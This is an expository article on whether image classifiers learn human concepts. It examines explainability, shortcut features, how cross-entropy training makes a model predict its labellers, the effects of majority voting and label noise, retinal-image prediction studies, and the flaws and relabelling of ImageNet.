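# Do classifiers learn what people would say? Human labels, human reasons and what a network represents

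## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "teapot". Engineers usually build one by supervised learning: they pair each example picture with the label it should get, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until its answers agree with the labels. The people who supply or check the labels are called labellers here. Nobody tells the model why a picture counts as a cat, and it can agree with its labellers nearly all the time without anyone knowing which properties of the picture its answers depend on. Whether such models come to rely on the same properties as people is a question for machine learning, psychology and philosophy. *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, described a closely related question as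 open.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, presented a programme on explainable AI to prospective bidders in August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed six things that the user of an AI system wants to know, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" A later slide from the same programme, in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, shows these questions beside an example. Under "Today", the system outputs only "This is a cat (p = .93)". Under "Tomorrow", it also gives reasons, which are that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and one further feature shown in a picture.

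Fur, whiskers and claws are reasons a person might give for calling an animal a cat, but they may not be the model's reasons. A programmer could attach that list to every picture labelled "cat" without looking inside the model, and the user would learn about cats but not about the system. The list also cannot be the whole explanation, since a dog has all three.

Under Gunning's 2016 plan for judging explanations, users would rate how clear and useful an explanation was, and a stock sentence could score very well on that. The plan also included a check on whether users could predict what the system would do. This check could separate a stock sentence from a true account, because the sentence about whiskers doesn't help users predict the behavior of a model that relies on the carpet.

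### How a classifier works

A classifier receives a digital picture as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point. It uses these to compute one number per label, none below zero and all adding up to 1, and its answer is the label with the highest number. If "cat" gets .93, the other labels share the remaining .07. The .93 is a measure of the classifier's confidence and does not show what in the picture produced it.

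Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of simple units stacked in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that enough of these units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The difficulty is finding the right weights. In training, a loss function scores how far the output is from the recorded label, and gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that should lower the score. Training repeats these steps over the whole collection of images, usually many times, and requires no information about features such as whiskers.

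The labelled distribution is the mix of inputs from which the labelled examples came, with each kind in its usual proportion. A collection of pet photographs from the internet will have many cats on sofas and very few drawn in charcoal or seen from below through a glass table. Engineers test a classifier on pictures that were not used in training, but they usually take those pictures from the same distribution, so a good test score mainly reflects performance on new pictures of the common kinds, such as cats on sofas.

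Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for the picture, called the layer's representation of it, and passes the list to the next layer. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of MIT course notes, treats such a list as a point in a space of many dimensions, so two pictures can lie close together or far apart.

A feature, as used here, is any property of the input that the model's output depends on, whether or not people have a word for it. A whisker can be a feature, and so can a faint regularity a few pixels wide that nobody has named. A human concept is narrower. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the stock of human concepts changes over time. Nobody had the concept "smartphone" a hundred years ago, for example. Researchers have devised several tests for whether a network has learned a given human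 concept, but they disagree about what the tests establish.

Most of the evidence comes from three network designs. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the image. It connects each unit only to a small neighbourhood of the layer below, so successive layers combine small local patterns into larger ones.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It alternates attention layers with steps that process every patch in the same way. As MIT's *Transformers* explains, the attention layers mix information across the patches, so distant parts of a picture can affect one another directly.

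A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text instead of from a fixed list of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned to predict whether a picture and a snippet of text belong together. To use CLIP as a classifier, one gives it the class names as candidate texts and picks the name that it scores as the best match for the picture.

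Researchers train and compare many of these models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The full collection holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to ImageNet's site. The most commonly used subset, described in Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*, has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The task is to assign each image to the correct category.

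### Reasons on request

Output like that in DARPA's "Tomorrow" is now easy to get. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) showed a few labelled pictures to each of four language models that accept images, then asked for the label of a new picture. In one condition the model gave only the label. In the other four it also had to justify the label, either in plain English, as a list of visible features, as if-then rules, or as axioms in a formal logic. Accuracy fell step by step from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the axioms.

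With 416 trials in each condition, the difference is about fifteen answers, so little can be concluded from its size. Still, it suggests that asking for reasons changes how the model chooses a label. If so, the reasons don't simply describe what the model does when it isn't asked for them. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite earlier work on language models with a similar conclusion, that the text of an explanation may differ from the model's internal computation. They also found that explanations identifying the class's distinguishing features tended to accompany correct labels. This could be because the reasons guided the answers, or because some pictures were easy both to label and to describe.

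CLIP allows a more direct test, because it can use the reasons to classify. In one popular method, a language model writes several descriptions of each class (a strawberry is red, has seeds and so on), and CLIP compares the picture with texts that each combine the class name with one description. On ImageNet, with one version of CLIP, this raises accuracy from 55.3% to 59.5%. The descriptions that match the picture also seem to explain the classification. But when Gare, Shi and colleagues removed the class names and kept only the descriptions, accuracy dropped to 15.5% (*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, 2026).

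In an earlier experiment, *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) kept the class names but replaced the descriptions with random words or strings of characters. With one version of CLIP, average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57%, compared with 58.56% for the real descriptions. With two other versions, the real descriptions gave higher accuracy, by about half a percentage point or less.

A blind guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the descriptions do carry some information about the pictures. Part of the reason accuracy was low was how the descriptions were chosen. When Gare and colleagues used training images instead of the class name to choose five descriptions per class from the same pool, accuracy rose to 19.4%. A larger pool with no limit of five raised it to 45.5%. In the original method, though, the descriptions that looked like reasons for calling something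 a strawberry contributed little to the classification. A test of written descriptions cannot show whether CLIP's image network itself responds to redness or seeds.

### Three claims

"The model judges as people do" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model gives the labels people would give to new pictures of the kind it trained on. It can also mean that the model reaches those labels through the features people use, or that its labels still match people's on other inputs, such as drawings, unusual viewpoints, scans from a different hospital or deliberately altered photographs. The first meaning doesn't imply either of the others, though people often assume it does.

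One of Freiesleben's examples is a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. As long as the wolves in the test pictures stand in snow and the huskies do not, its labels match the ones people would give. But the network does not use the animals themselves, so it will label a husky in a snowy field a wolf. Snow is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Shortcuts are more worrying in medicine. University of Richmond Magazine's *AI's Vision Problem* raises the possibility that a system for reading medical images may learn to rely on an image's source or a recurring artifact while appearing highly accurate.

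A model may also agree with people while using features that they do not use. Freiesleben's example is the texture typical of sweaters, which predicts sweaters very well in ordinary photographs. He suggests that people pay little attention to it, probably because other features are even more predictive and easier to see from a distance.

The reverse also happens. People use redness to recognise strawberries and will readily mention it, but the test images in ImageNet-Sketch are drawings, and every strawberry is a colourless outline. Gare and colleagues observe that the descriptions "red" and "ripe" always count against the right answer there. People can still easily recognise the strawberries from their outlines.

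A model could use every feature a person would list and still misclassify an image because it weighted them differently. In one demonstration, noise too faint for people to see made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben comments that even if something in the texture had become gibbon-like, the animal's shape should have outweighed it.

How closely a classifier needs to match people depends on its use. For sorting holiday photographs, its labels only need to match people's on familiar kinds of pictures. Explaining a "cat" label by the animal's whiskers is correct only if the model used the whiskers. For a car's camera in its first snowstorm, the labels must still match people's, however the model arrives at them.

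### Four kinds of feature

Freiesleben finds one argument widespread in machine learning: networks now do things that only people could do before, people use concepts to do these things, and so the networks must have developed the same concepts. The conclusion does not follow if other features would work as well. In his example, a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes could succeed with four different kinds of features. The last column below applies them to a cat.

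| Kind of feature | Sweater or shoe | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the class | The shape of the object | The build of the animal |
| Likely cue that people use | Pleats, shoelaces | Whiskers, pointed ears, claws |
| Likely cue that people do not use | Texture structures typical of sweaters | Fine regularities in the coat, a few pixels across |
| Spurious | Colours, fabrics or backgrounds peculiar to the dataset | The sofa |

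The cat fits the scheme less neatly than the sweater. Shape largely determines whether something is a sweater, but whether an animal is a cat arguably depends on its ancestry and anatomy, which a photograph shows only indirectly. A hairless cat with three legs and no whiskers is still a cat, so the fur, whiskers and claws in DARPA's example are cues, though good ones. A classifier that relied on them would be doing what people do, without having learned a definition.

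A classifier can get an excellent test score by relying on regularities in cats' coats or on the sofas that appear with them, though a person explaining why a picture shows a cat would mention neither. Accuracy on the labelled distribution does not show which one the classifier uses. Testing it on pictures of cats away from sofas does, because the coat is still there and the sofa is not.

Freiesleben concludes that networks may use features of all four kinds, and he speculates that the useful concepts people do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do. He argues that the features cannot all be spurious, because engineers routinely take a network trained for one task, adjust it with a modest number of new examples, and get excellent results on another. That would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. This is a good argument that some features are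 not spurious, but it does not show whether people use those features, since coat regularities would carry over to a new task as well as whiskers would.

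## What training on human labels asks of a classifier

A network that relies on the coat and one that relies on whiskers can finish training with the same score, because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the network gave to the recorded label. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gives "cat" 0.9 and "lynx" 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when the recorded label is "cat", and 2.303 nats when it is "lynx". It follows that the probabilities with the lowest average loss are a forecast of the labels people will supply.

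### The prediction with the lowest loss

People don't always agree with one another on how to label a picture, or even with their own earlier labels. In *Imprecise Oracles Impose Limits to Predictability in Supervised Learning*, Sifar and Srivastava (2021) found that people choosing between uncertain prospects did not always make the same choice when they faced the same problem again.

Let q(y|x) be the chance that the labelling procedure yields the label y for the picture x. The labelling procedure is everything that fixes a label: how the engineers found the pictures, what they asked the labellers, and how they combined the answers. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the same label. The model's expected loss on x is then

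−Σ q(y|x) ln p(y|x),

where the sum runs over all the labels. Adding and subtracting Σ q ln q splits this into two parts:

expected loss = H(q) + D(q‖p), with H(q) = −Σ q ln q and D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p).

H(q) is the entropy of the labels. It is zero when everyone gives the same label, grows as the answers spread out, and doesn't depend on the model. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labellers'. It is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, so −D = Σ q ln(p/q) is at most Σ q(p/q − 1), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. D is zero only when p and q agree on every label. The loss on x is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the labellers'.

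Suppose that ten people label a blurred photograph, seven say "cat" and three say "lynx", and take those proportions as q. A model that predicts 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "lynx" has an expected loss of 0.611 nats, which is the entropy of the ten answers and the lowest any prediction can achieve. A model that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.765 nats, which is 0.154 higher because the model gives "cat" more probability than the share of labellers who chose it.

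Most datasets store only one label for each picture, so training never presents the network with seven "cat" labels and three "lynx" labels for the same picture. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) proved in *Same Target, Different Basins* that this makes no difference to the expected loss, provided that each label is a fresh random draw from the labellers' answers. The reason lies in how training adjusts the scores that a network computes for each label and then converts to probabilities. When the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, each "cat" label raises the cat score in proportion to 0.1 and each "lynx" label lowers it in proportion to 0.9, so seven "cat" labels and three "lynx" labels lower it overall. At 0.7, seven increases proportional to 0.3 exactly cancel three decreases proportional to 0.7, and the score doesn't change. In an ordinary dataset, the ten labels would belong to ten different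 blurred photographs, and the changes would still cancel as long as the network treated the photographs alike.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, where each photograph has about fifty human labels. Some networks trained on the full proportions of labels for each picture. Others trained on one randomly drawn label per picture, redrawn on every pass through the data. Measured against the labellers' answers on new pictures, the two groups had almost the same cross-entropy (0.510 and 0.505) and the same accuracy (about 87%). In a control that gave each picture another picture's proportions, accuracy fell to 12%, compared with 10% for blind guessing.

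### What a majority vote changes

Many datasets do not keep the ten answers. A majority vote reduces seven "cat" and three "lynx" answers to the single label "cat" before training begins. This makes q 1 for "cat" and 0 for "lynx", which changes the best prediction.

| Model's prediction (cat / lynx) | Expected loss on the ten answers | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
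| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.010 |

A model that is 99% sure scores far worse on the ten answers than one that splits its probability evenly, but it scores best of the four on the majority label. The model is still predicting what the labelling procedure will yield, but the procedure now includes the vote. The meaning of the .93 in DARPA's "This is a cat (p = .93)" therefore depends on the training labels. If the model trained on individual answers, .93 is an estimate of the share of labellers who would say "cat". If it trained on majority labels, .93 is an estimate of how often a majority would say "cat" for pictures like this one, and every one of those majorities could be narrow.

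Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used three datasets to compare small networks trained on all the labellers' answers with ones trained only on the majority label. They measured the divergence between the networks' probabilities and the distribution of labellers' answers. Training on all the answers lowered this divergence from 0.596 to 0.406 on a set of photographs that included many disputed ones, from 0.367 to 0.319 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.430 to 0.361 on judgements of politeness. These are reductions of 32%, 13% and 16%, although Singh and colleagues give 32% as the average. Accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points on the sentence task and barely changed on the other two. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a similar pattern. Training on the full proportions instead of majority labels lowered cross-entropy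 from 0.728 to 0.510 but raised accuracy only from 85.7% to 86.9%.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue for keeping every annotator's answer, not only on matters of taste. They cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which graders agreed with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A dataset with only the majority label for each slide would not show this disagreement.

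### When a model can beat its labellers

A model that learns to predict labels can be more accurate than the people who supplied them, because it answers with the most probable label. Suppose each labeller has a 20% chance of mislabelling any given picture, independently of the other labellers. For every picture of a lynx, q then gives "lynx" a probability of 0.8. A model that matches q does the same, so it answers "lynx" every time. It is right on all the pictures, though each labeller is right on only 80% of them.

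Independent errors can be far more common than this without doing harm. If labellers spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong labels, the right label stays the most probable until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of labels. With ten labels, that is 90%. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to this extreme with GPT-2, a small language model. Simulated experts wrote sentences about a world of fictional people and places. Each expert had 20% of the facts right, and their errors were random and independent. A model trained on 100 experts' sentences answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. When it drew answers at random according to its probabilities, its accuracy stayed near the experts' 20%.

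The same step may help explain a strange result in Sifar and Srivastava's study, where some models predicted people's choices better than their own earlier choices did. Suppose someone picks the first of two options 70% of the time, at random. A model that always predicts the first option is right 70% of the time, but the person's previous choice matches the next one only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because both choices vary.

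*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 8.6 million points from an existing crop map of part of Maine. At 385 points where people had independently interpreted the land cover, the classifier agreed with them more often than the map did. People agreed with 69.3% of the old map's "cultivated" labels and 86% of the classifier's. The paper's explanation is that stray errors on the map follow no pattern in the satellite data, so the classifier doesn't reproduce them. The sample is small and comes from one area, but the improvement is largest where the old map was weakest, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

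When most labellers share a mistake, however, the classifier learns it. Suppose that 70% of labellers believe that a lynx is a kind of large cat and label it "cat". For pictures of lynxes, q then gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, and a model with the lowest possible loss answers "cat" every time, making the mistake more consistently than the labellers did. Voting also makes a shared mistake more frequent, although it reduces independent ones. If five people err independently 20% of the time and have two labels to choose from, their majority is right on 94% of pictures. If each of the five is drawn from a population in which 70% hold the wrong belief about lynxes, the majority is wrong on 84% of lynxes, and more voters would push that figure towards 100%. Basile and colleagues describe the same danger in tasks so difficult that the real experts are a minority. Similarly, a model trained on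 an evaluator's verdicts does best by giving the answer that the evaluator would judge correct, whether or not it is true.

Nobody can tell from the labels alone which kind of error is present. The seven "cat" and three "lynx" answers would be the same if the animal were a cat and 30% of people were wrong, or if it were a lynx and 70% were wrong. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most classification problems with faulty labels, the labels do not determine the best decision rule unless one already knows how the faults arise.

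Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Label Noise* how much label errors can reduce accuracy. Suppose the labels on some share of the pictures are not a reliable guide to the truth. In the worst case, every learning method's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at least (K − 1)/K times that share, where K is the number of possible labels, however many pictures it trains on. With two possible labels and a tenth of the pictures unreliably labelled, the gap is at least five percentage points. They also proved that ignoring label errors and training as usual is close to the best that any method can guarantee. More elaborate corrections need extra information about the labellers.

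### What the lowest loss leaves open

The argument concerns only the probabilities a network outputs, not how it computes them. If people's judgements depend on whiskers, a network must use something that varies with whiskers in its training pictures, but it need not use the whiskers themselves.

Training lowers the average loss over the labelled distribution, so each kind of picture counts in proportion to how common it is. If charcoal drawings of cats make up one picture in 100,000, a model that gives "cat" a probability of only 0.01 on all of them adds less than 0.00005 nats to its average loss. Kinds of picture that never occur have zero weight, so any output for them is compatible with the lowest loss. Freiesleben makes the same point about the theoretically best predictor, which has definite values only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. The cross-entropy argument is therefore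 consistent with a model that matches its labellers perfectly on every photograph of a pet and labels drawings at random.

Real networks may not reach the lowest loss. A finite network may not be able to represent q exactly, and gradient descent may not find the network's best weights. Freiesleben notes that the standard theorems of statistical learning theory don't guarantee success, because neural networks are too flexible for the theorems to apply. A network often has more weights than there are training pictures, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training labels perfectly, and most of these could do poorly on new pictures. He still concludes from the practical success of networks that they approximate the best predictor well in many cases.

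*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) shows one way classifiers can fail to minimize expected loss. Nakkiran and Bansal labelled photographs "animal" or "object", then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". A new cat then has a 0.7 probability of being labelled "animal", so a model with the lowest expected loss would answer "animal" every time. They trained a network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. It called roughly 30% of new cats objects, like another labeller with the same error rate, rather than always giving the majority label. Its answers for other animals were largely unaffected, so it had learned to distinguish cats from other animals even though no training label mentioned cats.

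Whether a classifier can become more accurate than its labellers depends on how it is trained as well as on the labels. One factor seems to be how long it trains on the same faulty label. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, drawing a new random label on each pass gave a cross-entropy of 0.503. When each label was kept for 5, 10 or 50 passes, the figure rose to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669. In most datasets the label never changes, and a large network can memorise it. Zhu and colleagues avoided much of this by training only a simple final layer on top of a representation that another network had learned without labels. That layer had little capacity to memorise individual errors, and the method achieved the best results at the time on a benchmark of photographs with real human labelling mistakes.

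### Labels that record facts

For most photographs, there is no way to decide whether a classifier has learned to recognise cats or to predict what people would call a cat. If every labeller correctly says "cat", q gives "cat" a probability of 1, and a model that matches q agrees with both the labellers and the truth. The objection that the classifier learns about cats, and that people's opinions have nothing to do with it, can therefore be tested only on pictures that people get wrong. Finding those pictures requires some source other than human judgement.

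In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) used 804 images of melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, and harmless moles. Every image had a biopsy result, and an average of about 21 dermatologists had also judged each one by eye. The researchers trained networks on either the biopsy results or the dermatologists' majority verdicts, and tested each network against both.

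| Labels used in training | Agreement with the dermatologists' majority | Agreement with the biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

Each network agreed best with the kind of label it had trained on. The network trained on the dermatologists' labels matched the biopsies about as often as the dermatologists' majority did on the test images (65%), so it had not corrected their mistakes. The dermatologists must have shared many of those mistakes. If 21 people each erred independently 30% of the time, their majority would be wrong on fewer than 3% of images, but here it was wrong on 34%. All of these lesions had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and Hekler and colleagues expect dermatologists to do better in ordinary practice. The study is also small and tested a single network design.

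Hekler and colleagues' figures show that a network can learn to give many of the same verdicts as dermatologists, including some of the wrong ones. The researchers infer that their networks can find the features dermatologists look for, but the figures don't establish that, because a network could produce the same table by using any property of the image that predicts those verdicts.

When labels record facts rather than people's judgements of a picture, q(y|x) is the chance that the fact holds for a patient whose picture looks like x, and a model can learn to predict it even if no person can. In the best-known example, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The photographs came from 284,335 patients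 and were paired with facts about them such as age, sex and whether they smoked. The researchers tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from a British health study and 999 from an American eye-screening service.

The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups, meaning that a randomly chosen man's photograph had a 97% chance of getting a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. In the larger group, the networks' age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, while always guessing the group's average age would be off by 7.06. The results were weaker for smoking (AUC 0.71) and for serious heart problems in the following five years (0.70). The result for heart problems is close to the 0.72 of an established risk calculator, but it is based on only 150 cases.

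Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, repeated the result for sex with a different network and about 174,000 training photographs. Their network reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%, but accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from a specialist eye hospital. Most of the fall came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the retina. The network was right for 69.4% of these eyes, compared with 85.4% of the others. Such eyes were rarer in the mostly healthy population that supplied the training photographs, so a classifier can still do worse on unfamiliar pictures when its training labels record a fact.

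Even a factual label comes from a procedure. The sex labels in Korot and colleagues' data came from a central health register, and some participants had amended their entries. In one test photograph, the recorded sex differed from the patient's genetic sex, and the network's prediction was counted as an error because it matched the genetic sex. One such match could easily be luck, but the scoring shows that the test measured agreement with the register.

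Retina specialists can't readily tell a patient's sex from these photographs. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and asked which was the man's. The 26 ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, and the 31 people without medical expertise were right 52.0% of the time. Neither result was distinguishable from guessing.

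Delavari and colleagues then tried to find out what a network was using to tell men's retinas from women's. They trained and tested one on 4,746 photographs, studied images that highlighted or exaggerated what affected its answers, and listed 14 possible differences. Five of these were confirmed in two further sets of photographs. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was darker. After about 15 minutes of training on such differences, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the other group 66.2%.

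People can therefore learn to see part of what a network detects, even when none of them could have given it as a reason beforehand. The size of that part is uncertain. Delavari and colleagues' network did only about as well as the people they trained, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of photographs. The trained ophthalmologists' score of 65.9% on pairs is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66, because the two measure the same thing. Poplin and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.97, but on different photographs.

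## What human labels record

The labels in ImageNet began as search queries. Its builders took class names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered them into several search engines. They sometimes translated the name or added a broader term, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet". Each picture's proposed label came from the query that found it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then saw grids of pictures with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia. They ticked every picture that contained an object of that class, however cluttered the scene, and the builders kept those that a convincing majority had ticked. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that these labellers never chose between labels and didn't know what the other classes were.

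ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, but a labeller who sees a terrier under the heading "Norfolk terrier" has little reason to reject it. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the task with other plausible labels as well as the recorded one. For nearly 40% of pictures, labellers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. They accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose among several.

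An ImageNet label therefore means roughly that a search for the name returned the picture and that most labellers did not object. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the pictures in a class can differ from its definition. WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the class also contains tigers and small South American wild cats that are also called tiger cats. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, labelled 23.8% of the class's training pictures as tigers. This estimate is probably close, because the model correctly classified 99.2% of the pictures in the tiger class and labelled none of the tabbies as tigers. In the class "black-footed ferret", an endangered species, an expert found that only one of the 50 validation pictures showed a black-footed ferret and 80% showed domestic ferrets.

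Because the loss rewards mistakes that the labels share, a classifier trained on such labels learns to call a pet ferret a black-footed ferret.

### Which object gets the label

An ImageNet picture has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Tsipras and colleagues compared that label with people's own choice for 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class. For each picture, they combined the recorded label with the top five guesses of ten classifiers, which gave about 14 possible labels. Nine labellers checked each possible label using the original yes-or-no task. If a label other than the recorded one remained plausible, another group saw the remaining labels side by side, gave one label to each distinct object and identified the main object.

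Most labellers found objects from more than one class in 2,156 pictures. In 650 of these, most labellers chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. The classifiers still gave ImageNet's label for these pictures much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random.

One example is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Photographs of it usually show a soldier in uniform, and people tend to name the uniform as the main object, while the classifiers answer "pickelhaube". Suppose a search for "pickelhaube" yields 50 pictures, all with uniforms, and a search for "military uniform" yields 50, two of them with the helmet. Of the 52 pictures that show both, 50 have the label "pickelhaube". A classifier that detects both objects therefore minimizes its loss by giving "pickelhaube" a probability of 96%.

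Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models learn this kind of asymmetry, and warn that it may not hold outside ImageNet. They did not test which parts of the pictures the models used. The helmet is plainly visible, so this case needn't involve any feature that people can't see. The classifier may detect the same two objects as a person and differ only in which one it names.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, tried to measure how much models gain from such preferences. They relabelled the validation set of 50,000 pictures, keeping the old label wherever six models all agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged up to eight candidate labels at a time. The researchers then calculated how often a random choice among a picture's valid labels would match ImageNet's label. For the class "desktop computer" it would match 29.9% of the time,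 because those pictures usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two of the best models matched ImageNet's label for that class 71.1% of the time, and VGG-16, an older network, matched it 60.0% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues conclude that the models exploit biases in the labelling procedure, but their baseline treats every valid label as equally apt. If a search for "desktop computer" tends to find pictures in which the computer is prominent, a person who named the main object would also beat the baseline. The 650 pictures in Tsipras and colleagues' study are better evidence, because people chose a different main object from the one the label names.

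Classes with the same meaning are another test, because models can't use prominence to tell them apart. WordNet's "sunglass" is a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's pictures under that name show sunglasses, which also have their own class. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that more accurate models use labelling biases to pick the "correct" one of two equivalent classes. They can do this only when the image searches for the two classes returned visibly different pictures. For some confusing pairs, Tsipras and colleagues found no model that did much better than chance.

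The models improved by people's standards even as they learned the quirks of ImageNet's labels, though learning those quirks made their progress look larger than it was. Among the models that Beyer and colleagues compared, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels was associated with 0.86 points on the new ones for the less accurate half and 0.51 for the more accurate half. The two best single models matched the new labels on about 90.5% of pictures, slightly more often than ImageNet's own labels did (90.0%). One of these models, BiT-L, could have been favoured because it had helped to supply the candidate labels, but the other, Noisy Student, had not helped to supply them.

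### The 2026 relabelling

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) presented new labels for the whole validation set. Seven trained labellers studied the pictures in each class before labelling any of them, and rewrote class definitions that did not fit. They then drew boxes around the objects that stood out at first sight. The paper reports that about 12% of the old labels were wrong, including those for the 3.8% of pictures that contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. It also reports that 33.3% of pictures had more than one valid label.

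Volkov and colleagues scored several kinds of model on the pictures with at least one valid label. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid label, and treated pairs such as "laptop" and "notebook computer" as the same. Supervised classifiers and vision-language models chose among the 1,000 classes. The multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, named the main object in free text, and a separate text model matched each answer to the class name closest in meaning.

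| Model | Source of its classes | Old labels | New labels | Pictures with one valid label, not the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet training labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet training labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| DINOv3 | Labels of similar ImageNet training pictures | 86.5% | 87.7% | 35.9% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Class names | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
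| GPT-5.4 | Class names | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Class names | 70.9% | 77.0% | 45.7% |

The models that learned their classes from ImageNet's training labels gained at most 1.2 points from the new labels, while the multimodal language models gained 5 to 6. The two groups swap order in the last column. Volkov and colleagues infer that models which rely less on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality. A stronger reading is that the supervised models have learned the old labels' mistakes.

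Relabelling raised EVA-02's score by only 0.05 points, but it changed whether many of the model's answers counted as correct. The relabellers rejected and replaced the old label on 4,150 pictures. EVA-02 had given one of the new labels on about 1,400 of these, so those answers went from wrong to right. Its total number of correct answers rose by only about 25, so nearly as many others must have gone from right to wrong. That could happen only where EVA-02 had given the rejected old label, so it gave that label on at least a third of the 4,150 pictures. The same calculation gives at least 14% for SigLIP 2, which learned from pictures paired with text. A model can therefore make some of the old labels' mistakes without training on ImageNet's labels.

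The scoring rule explains part of the language models' gain. GPT-5.4 gained about 2,450 correct answers, and at most 1,830 of them can have come from replaced labels. At least a quarter came from pictures whose old label is still valid but where another object's name now counts too. Accepting extra names can't explain the last column of the table, where each picture has only one valid label.

Class names also matter. The validation pictures in the class "canoe" all show kayaks, while the training pictures mostly show canoes. When Kisel and colleagues changed the class's name to "kayak", OpenCLIP's accuracy on it rose from 48% to 100%. A supervised classifier can't benefit from a new name, because it learned the class from the training pictures. Better names also raise a model's score on the old labels, so they alone don't produce a gain from relabelling. But the relabellers also redefined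 some classes to fit the validation pictures, and a model that receives the new name can follow the new definition.

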